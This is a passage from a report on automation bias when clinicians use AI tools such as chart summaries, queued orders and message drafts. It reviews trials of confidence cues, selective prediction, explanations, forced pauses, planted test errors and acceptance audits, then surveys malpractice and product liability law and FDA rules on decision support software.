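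Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9), a useful gain for something that takes a second or two to read. This is an average over six cases, three of which had planted errors. If the whole gain came from those three, it was about 15 points on them, but the cues may also have helped by making physicians trust correct advice more. The trial tested both cues together. The light probably accounted for most of the gain, since a general accuracy figure is the same for every case and can't show which advice is wrong.

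The light would be much less informative in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. When half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are correct. When 1 in 200 pieces of advice is wrong, only 4% of red lights are correct. Doctors would soon learn to ignore the light, as Joan's doctor ignored his risk flags.

### When the checkers make the same mistake

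A light based on other models' assessments also fails when those models share the error. In the Lahore trial, one of the three checkers was GPT-5.1, the same model that gave the advice. This may not have mattered much, because the researchers had planted the errors and the checkers were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, another copy of the same model is more likely to miss it.

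Using models from different companies to check each other helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike among the larger and more accurate models, which a clinic would want as checkers.

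Confidence ratings have a similar weakness. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) found that models' stated confidence reflected how much they expected others to agree with an answer, and poorly predicted whether the answer was right. If all three checkers had learned the same outdated dose limit, they might rate a dangerous prescription at 96, 97 and 98, and the light would be orange, as it would be for most good advice.

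Another option is to ask one model the same question several times and see whether its answers differ. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, asking models that a hospital can run on its own computers each question ten times. Disagreement identified wrong answers moderately well on questions about long patient records, with an AUROC of 0.73 (0.5 is guessing). On questions about where emergency patients should go next, it was little better than guessing, at 0.56. The models repeated their wrong answers to these questions almost as consistently as their right ones. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that the method finds arbitrary errors but misses confident, repeatable ones, which worry clinicians most.

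None of these checks would have helped Joan, because her record lacked the scanned letter. If three models had compared "kidney disease stable" with that record, or one model had done so ten times, every comparison would have rated the statement correct.

### Withholding uncertain advice

Software could instead hide its low-confidence advice so that the advice can't mislead anyone. Researchers call this selective prediction. When advice is hidden, clinicians should be as accurate as they are unaided, provided they behave as if they had no AI.

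*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians. As in the team's 2023 study, the clinicians read cases of breathing failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause separately or together. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, the AI was wrong about at least one condition. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

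The results below cover only the conditions on which the software would withhold its prediction:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a real condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of accuracy that clinicians lost by seeing them. It removed nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. Leaving patients untreated may be the worse mistake in breathing failure, since delaying antibiotics can kill a patient with pneumonia.

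Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may take the missing prediction to mean that the AI found nothing. Or they may focus on the predictions they can see, so that a patient with "heart failure: likely" and no prediction shown for pneumonia gets treated for heart failure alone. Most clinical software encourages the first interpretation because it shows no alert when it finds no problem. Joan's doctor made a similar inference when no metformin warning appeared.

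The study didn't test these explanations directly. Every clinician in the second group had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, so if they did misinterpret withheld predictions, a written explanation wasn't enough to prevent it. Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the share of real conditions left untreated was only 2 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the others. Practice may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. All the clinicians also treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the increase.

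Software in a real clinic would do worse, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and the software wouldn't have those. They hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. When Eryılmaz and colleagues instead discarded the half of the answers on which a model was least consistent, accuracy on the rest rose by 4 to 10 points. Many of the discarded answers will have been right, and clinicians would have lost the benefit of them.

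### Who goes first

A clinician who decides before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer with physicians who answered after. The 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. Of these, 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise. The software could also show both groups where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments.

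In one trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone scored 87%. The trial was too small to distinguish 85% from 82%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16).

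This result doesn't establish that the AI should go first. GPT-4 was better than the physicians at these cases, and nobody had planted errors in its answers, so the physicians who moved closest to it would tend to score highest. The result could reverse with a weaker AI, or on cases where a strong one is wrong. Even with GPT-4, the second group's scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted it, though they rose in 36%.

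The AI seemed to anchor on the physicians as well. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them, and in 3% when it was not, despite instructions to disregard the physician's answer. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little information and could make a physician more confident in a mistake. Developers could avoid this by having the model answer before giving it the physician's diagnoses.

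Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow for the improvement, because an earlier trial that used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4 found almost no improvement. That is plausible, but experience with generative AI may explain part of the difference, since only 8% of the new participants had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Physicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare it with. A doctor who has already written "kidneys worse, check medicines" will notice if the kidneys are listed as stable in the AI summary. Judging first also keeps her in practice and leaves a record of whether the AI changed her mind. It added little time in the trial. Cases took 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did, although the gap grew to 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the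 instructions.

Forming a view before reading the AI's summary could take much more work when preparing for a clinic visit. The physicians in the trial had the whole case on one page, while a family doctor has to find the facts in the record, which is the work the summary is meant to save. It might be easier to look at the newest results and outside letters first, then read the summary. Nobody appears to have tested this approach, but it might take no extra time, since clinicians at NYU Langone spent about three minutes on each chart with or without AI summaries.

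### Explanations and source links

An explanation should help a clinician catch an error by exposing the faulty step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this in 2026 with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats, with its own mistakes left in:

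| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to trust the answer. The last column doesn't really support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice just as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. Some of the advantage came from the AI, which got one more case in twenty right when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead after a statistical adjustment for this.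 But in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the ranked list.

The 80% figure for the ranked list is a concern for software that lists possible diagnoses, such as PreA and AMIE. A list of five can look complete, so a radiologist may choose from it without considering what is missing. The figure is rough because the AI was wrong on only a few cases, and those cases differed between formats. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the AI.

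Other evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, cites reviews in which explanations did not consistently improve decisions. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) mention a study in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. They also point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

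The effort of checking may explain some of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Source links should therefore help, because they take the reader straight to the right passage. But they also have to make contrary evidence easy to find. CORA's citations made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, and a link can't lead to a fact that the summary left out.

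### Training

Training is the easiest remedy to introduce, but it is one of the least tested. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial showing that flawed advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but the trial did not show whether the course helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked with a chatbot. It notes that little research exists on automation bias at this stage of training.

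Practice on realistic AI mistakes is probably more useful than general warnings. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. No trial supports this recommendation, but the reasoning is good, because a doctor who has missed an omission planted in a simulation knows what one looks like. Training takes hours away from patients, and clinics would have to repeat it as the software and its typical errors change.

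### Forced pauses

A forced pause, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, interrupts clinicians before they approve an AI suggestion. The software may delay its answer, ask for the clinician's answer first, or require a reason why the AI could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, summarises earlier work in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People disliked the most effective designs and found them cumbersome.

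The benefit of forced pauses doesn't always carry over to clinical decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of forced pause failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the pauses most. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) only proposes an experiment on how forced pauses and explanations affect diagnosis.

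A ten-second pause before each of 100 daily approvals would also add almost 17 minutes to a doctor's day, and a doctor who has to type a reason each time will soon type "ok" instead of a real reason. Pauses make more sense for a few dangerous decisions, such as a new dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

### Planted test errors

Clinic software could occasionally insert a known error into a draft, check whether the clinician catches it, and then reveal it. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Doctors with a good tool almost never see it fail, and planted errors would address that problem. The clinic could also directly measure how well its doctors check drafts, because it would know where each planted error is.

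Suppose ten doctors each read 20 summaries a day and the software plants an error in one summary in 100. Each doctor would see about one planted error a week, and the clinic would have about 40 results a month. That is enough to estimate the share of errors the doctors catch to within about 15 percentage points, but the estimate for any one doctor would remain rough for most of a year.

The Lahore trials and the simulation with flawed message drafts show that planted errors can be used to measure vigilance, but no published trial seems to have tested whether regular exposure to them improves vigilance with clinical AI. Doctors might learn to spot the planted errors and still miss real ones, or come to distrust good summaries. The main danger is that a planted error could reach a patient. The software would have to reveal the error as soon as the doctor closed the summary, and block any order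 or message based on it. Practice charts would be safer, but doctors would know they were being tested.

### Audits of acceptance and override

Clinics can easily count how often doctors accept AI suggestions, and a very high rate may look like automation bias. The rate means little without knowing which suggestions were right. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 queued orders, of which 50 are wrong, and each approves 900:

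| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right orders approved | 895 | 855 |
| Wrong orders approved | 5 | 45 |
| Right orders rejected | 55 | 95 |
| Wrong orders rejected | 45 | 5 |

Clinics A and B both report an acceptance rate of 90%, but Clinic A's doctors catch 90% of the wrong orders, while Clinic B's doctors are as likely to approve a wrong order as a right one.

To tell the two clinics apart, an auditor has to check a sample of their orders for errors, and the difference is easier to see in rejected orders. Among 100 approved orders, about one would be wrong at clinic A and five at clinic B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 100 rejected orders, 45 would be wrong at clinic A and five at clinic B. Reviewing 100 rejected orders at five minutes each takes about eight hours. If the software also records the clinician's own plan first, the auditor can calculate correction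 and retention rates, as Chanda and colleagues did for CORA.

Acceptance rates can also change when the quality of the advice hasn't. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which override rates depended on whether the advice was assertive or cautious, and physicians under heavy mental load rejected more of it. If a clinic's override rate rises in January, the cause may be the workload of a busy flu season.

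The amount of editing is also a poor measure of safety. In a pilot at NYU Langone, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries of hospital stays than of physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who reviewed them found more errors in the AI versions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

### Summaries, orders and messages

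None of these AI experiments tested a remedy on chart summaries, queued orders or message drafts in a working clinic. This report therefore infers how well each remedy would suit each tool, based on how the tools fail.

Chart summaries mostly fail by leaving things out, and explanations, traffic lights and second models are poorly suited to catching omissions unless they can draw on documents the summary missed. Showing doctors what the software didn't read would probably help more. "One scanned letter from urgent care not included" would have given Joan's doctor a reason to open that letter, and "eGFR 49, fourteen months ago" would have shown him that the result was old. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that the notice should tell the doctor to check the letter, because he could take a neutral notice to mean that the letter didn't matter. Testing doctors on practice charts with missing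 facts would show whether they read such notices.

For queued orders, an unaided first judgement adds almost no work when the doctor chooses the treatment before the software prepares the order. If the software proposes the treatment, it could first prompt the doctor to enter a plan. The order could also display the facts it depends on, so that a larger dose of metformin always appeared beside the latest kidney result and its date. A forced pause is worth considering for the few orders that could do serious harm. Audits suit orders well because the doctor's decision to approve or reject each one is recorded.

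Offering alternatives might also help. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* describes a trial that did not involve AI, in which 62% of physicians chose an alternative treatment when the software offered at least two, compared with 44% when it offered one. Offering more than two made no further difference. But all the options in that trial were appropriate, and the radiologists' experience with ranked lists shows what can happen when the first option is wrong.

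With message drafts, the most dangerous errors in the simulation were missed emergencies. Before showing a draft, the software could ask the doctor whether the patient needs care today. Answering takes a few seconds and makes her read about a symptom such as a swollen leg before she reads a calm and well-written reply. Messages are also a good place for planted errors, because the software can stop a flawed draft when the doctor presses "send".

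## Who is legally responsible when AI advice contributes to harm?

A patient can sue a doctor for approving a wrong AI suggestion, even if the clinic chose the software and left the doctor no time to check it. It is less clear who would have to pay. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there are few legal precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability. Lawyers therefore reason mostly from the ordinary law of negligence.

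### What a patient has to prove

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone you owed a duty of care. The patient has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is rarely in dispute, because a doctor who takes on a patient owes one. A breach is a failure to meet the standard of care, which is the care the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same position. Other doctors usually testify about that standard. A bad outcome doesn't prove a breach, since careful doctors also miss things.

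Martin Hale, an invented 58-year-old patient, went to an emergency department with chest pain, and a CT scan showed a small lump in his lung. The radiologist's report advised another scan in three months. Six weeks later Martin saw his family doctor, who had read an AI chart summary that left out the scan. Nobody ordered the follow-up scan. A year after that visit Martin coughed up blood, and by then he had cancer that had spread.

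The damage is plain, but causation could be difficult to prove. Under the traditional rule, Martin has to show that the delay more likely than not prevented a cure. If his chance of a cure was 70% when he saw his doctor and is 10% now, he can probably show this. If his chance was only 40% when he saw his doctor, the cancer would probably have killed him anyway, and he gets nothing, although the delay took away three quarters of his chance. Some US states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, often in proportion. In those states, he might receive 30% of the full amount, for the 30 percentage points he lost.

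### Four possible defendants

Martin's lawyer would probably start with the doctor, by arguing that a reasonable doctor would have opened the report of a recent emergency visit. The doctor could reply that his colleagues rely on summaries too. This defence might work eventually, because reasonable practice changes with doctors' tools, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI. It is risky today because following an AI recommendation does not automatically meet that standard, according to Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, which gives a malpractice insurance view. The doctor would be in a worse position if he had ordered the scan himself, since he would have known to expect a result.

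The clinic is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so Martin could sue it without showing that its managers did anything wrong. He could also argue that the managers were careless, for example by setting the software to skip outside reports, ignoring complaints about missing results, or booking visits so tightly that nobody could check a summary. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) says that new California laws make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for clinical AI.

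To win a negligence claim against the AI developer, Martin would need to show that the company was careless in designing or testing the tool, or in what it told doctors. The company would answer that it had told doctors to check the record. US courts have long accepted a similar argument from drug makers, who can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. But the warning has to be adequate. "Always check the output" may not be enough if the company's own tests showed that summaries tend to omit scan findings.

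The EHR vendor may have developed the model itself, or it may supply records to another company's model. If the model never received the scan report, the fault probably lies with the EHR vendor or the clinic's settings. If the model received the report and left it out, as Epic's older tool did with the transplant assessment, the developer is more likely at fault. Martin can't tell from the summary which happened. He needs the log of what went into the model, but it may no longer exist. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), and Martin learned of his cancer a year after the visit.

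All four would have reason to blame one another. The companies could argue that the summary made no difference because a doctor with three minutes to read a chart would have missed the report anyway. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects such finger-pointing to make lawsuits harder for patients. He also thinks patients will struggle to get information about how an AI product works and to prove that it caused the harm.

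### When the doctor follows or overrides the advice

AI advice can be right or wrong, and a doctor can follow or override it. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered what each combination means for a doctor's liability. The answer also depends on whether the AI recommended standard care or something unusual, because the law holds doctors liable only when they depart from the standard of care and a patient is harmed as a result:

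| | AI recommended standard care | AI recommended unusual care |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor follows | No harm | No harm |
| AI right, doctor overrides | Harm, doctor liable | Harm, doctor probably not liable |
| AI wrong, doctor follows | Harm, doctor probably not liable | Harm, doctor liable |
| AI wrong, doctor overrides | No harm | No harm |

The table assumes that a doctor who overrides unusual advice gives standard care instead. On this analysis, a doctor's liability depends less on whether the AI was right than on whether the care was standard. Martin's doctor belongs in the right-hand column of the third row because he followed the summary, and leaving a suspicious lump without a second scan is not standard care.

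This encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which is the legally safest way to use it, as Radiology Business noted in its account of the article. But doctors who use it this way lose much of what it could add. When AI correctly suggests an unusual treatment, a doctor takes on legal risk by following the suggestion and almost none by ignoring it.

Price and colleagues expected this to change slowly. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. If the standard of care comes to include AI, the second row changes, and a doctor who ignores a correct but unusual recommendation could be liable too. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors already have reason to worry about overriding AI, at least when it has found something they missed.

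### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, researchers led by a team at Brown University gave more than 1,300 people a description of an invented malpractice case. In one version, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the AI had agreed with the radiologist or flagged the abnormality, and told some participants how often the AI was wrong.

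Bettelheim reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had missed it too. The two percentages alone don't measure the AI's influence, since many people would blame a radiologist for missing a brain bleed even without AI. But Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

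The jurors had some reason to blame the radiologist. If software found the bleed, it was presumably visible, and the flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors see only the one flag that turned out to be right. Most risk flags are false, so a doctor who dismissed one after a proper look would usually have been correct. Participants who learned the AI's error rate judged the radiologist less harshly, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. A defence lawyer would want to present that error rate as evidence, but can do so only if somebody has measured it.

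A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed after looking at the scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% of those who read about one look thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read about two. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

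The radiologist's second look didn't help the patient, because it led to the same wrong conclusion. Jurors may have taken it as a sign of diligence, though Penn State, one of the universities involved, says the study didn't explore their reasons. A clinic could therefore adopt a routine that protects its doctors in court without catching more errors. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who co-wrote the study, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals can use such results when they buy AI, set a workflow or decide whether to settle a case.

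These experiments are a rough guide to real trials. The participants read a short description, whereas real jurors hear witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue before they decide. The 72.9% is a share of individual opinions, not of trials that a radiologist would lose. No similar experiment seems to have covered chart summaries, so it is unclear how jurors would treat Martin's doctor. They might be lenient because the software missed the lump too, or harsh because he never opened the report.

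Doctors may respond to the legal risk by doing whatever the AI suggests. Bernstein is concerned about defensive medicine, meaning tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. If a clinic followed up every AI flag to protect itself legally, most of the people it tested would not have the condition.

### Why a stored record can help or hurt

EHR software can store what the AI advised, when the advice appeared, and what the clinician did next. In a lawsuit, the patient's lawyers can usually obtain such records.

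Suppose a doctor dismisses an AI warning about a patient's kidneys and writes "kidney specialist repeated blood test yesterday, awaiting result". If the patient later suffers kidney failure, the note is good evidence that the doctor considered the warning and had a reason to wait. Without the note, the record shows only that a correct warning appeared and that the doctor closed it two seconds later. That record would make it easier for the patient to prove carelessness than if the clinic had never bought the software.

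According to Bizcommunity, insurers require clinicians to record, at the time, why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. That is good advice for an important diagnosis, but doctors who had to do it for every AI suggestion they approved would soon paste in a stock phrase, and a record full of identical reasons would look bad in court.

The record can also count against a doctor who followed the advice. It may show that Martin's doctor had the summary open for eight seconds and never opened the emergency report. But it might also show that the doctor had 24 patients that day and that the report was one of 60 unread documents, which would support a claim against the clinic.

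### Product liability in the United States

Patients do not always have to prove carelessness. Under product liability law in most US states, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the company was. A product can be defective because of its manufacture, its design, or the company's failure to warn about a risk.

Courts developed product liability rules for physical goods such as cars and ladders, and have often treated software as a service or as information. An AI chart summary is hard to classify because the clinic pays for access over the internet, and the output is different for every patient and consists of words that a professional is supposed to judge.

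Courts may be changing their approach. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating its app as a product for the claims about its design. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, sees a wider trend of courts holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. But Character.AI's chatbot talked directly to the teenager, so there was no doctor whom the company could blame.

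Even if a court accepts that a chart summary is a product, the patient may have to propose a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. Cohen thinks this will be difficult in AI cases. Martin would find it very hard to show how the developer should have trained its model. He might do better with a simpler alternative, such as a list under each summary of the documents it doesn't cover. A rival product that already had such a list would be strong evidence that the design was feasible.

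### The EU's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Cognizant notes that companies that embed AI in medical devices, apps or patient support programmes count as manufacturers under the directive.

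If Martin lived in the EU, he would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that anyone had been careless. To make this easier to prove, the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once he has made a plausible case. If the technology's complexity still made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume the defect or the causal link, provided he showed that it was likely. The company could not escape liability to him through a term in its contract with the clinic.

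A patient harmed by an AI summary's omission could still lose a claim against the software company. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a perfect summary. If the software leaves out one important scan in 500 and a hurried doctor misses one in 50, the company will argue that its product makes patients safer. Courts will have to decide whether that argument defeats a claim by a patient whose scan was left out. Each country's own negligence law still governs claims against the doctor.

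### Contracts, insurance and the claims so far

A contract between a clinic and a software company can change who finally pays, and the doctor whose work is at issue may never have seen it. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the clinic and 40% to the developer. The developer owes $800,000. But if the clinic has signed an indemnification clause, a promise to cover the developer's legal losses, the developer can make the clinic pay that amount.

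Licence terms can also help a company avoid liability altogether. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which Alabama's Supreme Court decided in 2023. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Most tools in clinics today come with similar terms. But the ruling doesn't bind other states, and this defence gets weaker as software does more without a doctor's decision.

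Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI labs over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. He says the health care provider is still the liable party in most US states (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

According to Bizcommunity, malpractice insurers treat AI as a tool and hold whoever signs off on its conclusion responsible. A few AI companies have started to buy their own malpractice insurance. One is Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, and Anderson thinks this may be a sign that technology companies expect to share liability. Insurance also matters to patients, because they can collect little from a judgment against an uninsured start-up with no money.

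No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to decide who pays when a clinician relies on an LLM's advice. The best-known new claim, *Winters v. OpenAI*, does not involve a clinician. According to McCullough, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. He had told ChatGPT about dizziness and blood pressure problems, and alleges that it advised him to stay in his recliner. A few weeks later he nearly died of a blood clot in his lungs, which he links to the lack of movement.

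Winters's lawyers say ChatGPT acted as a medical authority with none of the responsibility. In *Don't Blame AI for Your Own Medical Problems*, Gillespie replies that Winters failed to take responsibility for his own health and that ChatGPT constantly tells users to consult a doctor. No court has tested these allegations yet. The outcome may show how much a general warning protects an AI company, but a company that sells to clinics can also point to a trained professional who approved the output.

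### Should the person who approves answer for the harm?

Some argue that clinicians should be responsible for the AI advice they approve because they can examine the patient, ask another question and refuse the suggestion, while the software company cannot. They also argue that doctors would have less reason to check the software if they could pass the blame to it. Holding the clinician responsible is also simpler for patients, who can sue the person who treated them without working out which company's software omitted a scan. Many doctors accept this, including most of the GP trainees interviewed in Germany.

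Critics reply that it is unfair to blame people for errors they had no time or means to catch. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes, wrote that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

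The evidence that approval often fails as a check supports the critics but also creates a legal problem for patients. In the simulation with flawed message drafts, most physicians missed each flaw. If most competent physicians would miss an error, a doctor can argue that missing it did not breach the standard of care. Courts only occasionally find a whole profession's usual practice careless. A patient who loses against the doctor for this reason, and can't prove that the software was defective, receives no compensation.

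There is also a practical argument for putting more of the cost on companies. If each check took two minutes, doctors would need over 500,000 hours to check one month of Epic's summaries. A developer that finds out why its summaries leave out scan reports can fix the problem for everyone. But the developer won't know that a particular patient bought painkillers last week, so doctors still have to catch some errors.

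The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants to shift liability away from doctors. In the AMA (2026) survey, 81% of physicians used AI at work, and clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in it. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) describes an AMA framework of 13 October 2026 that assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA criticised vendors' indemnification clauses in another framework that month.

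In November the AMA went further and called for new laws. It wants them to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, and to require AI companies to carry liability insurance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be liable for its errors. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation, based on incomplete test results, that the physician can't verify, which is similar to what happened to Joan. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring the software's performance.

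The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from these laws, and its positions aren't entirely consistent. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA adopted a policy in June that clinical AI should work at the direction of the treating physician. By the AMA's own principle, more authority should bring more accountability.

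NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describes the proposal that is hardest to defend, which is to protect physicians who decline to follow AI advice. Under a modest version, overriding AI would not be negligent in itself, but patients could still sue over poor care. That would be a sensible response to the mock juror results. A broad version would protect even a doctor who ignored a correct and urgent warning without a reason. The patient couldn't hold the developer liable either, because the software had worked.

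The AMA's four tests are a better guide to responsibility than its broad shield. A doctor who dismisses a clear warning about a patient in front of him has the authority to act, knows the risk and can prevent the harm, so he should be held responsible for it. Martin's doctor had the authority, but he didn't know about the lump, and other people had decided what the summary would cover and how long he had to read it. He should arguably bear some of the blame for not opening a recent emergency report. The clinic and the companies should bear more if they knew that summaries left out scans but gave him no sign that one was missing.

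## What do regulators require, and when may AI act without a clinician's approval?

Regulators decide which software needs government review before clinics use it and which decisions only a licensed clinician may make. In the United States, many tools used around an outpatient visit avoid that review, on the assumption that a clinician can check their output. Utah is now testing letting AI issue prescriptions without a clinician checking them first.

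### The line between a device and decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps diagnose or treat disease can be one. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria:

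1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other, such as symptoms, a lab result or a radiologist's written report.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

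A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a series of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the series fails the first criterion.

The fourth criterion deals with automation bias. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, list the information it uses, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. These are recommendations, and developers may find other ways to make the advice reviewable.

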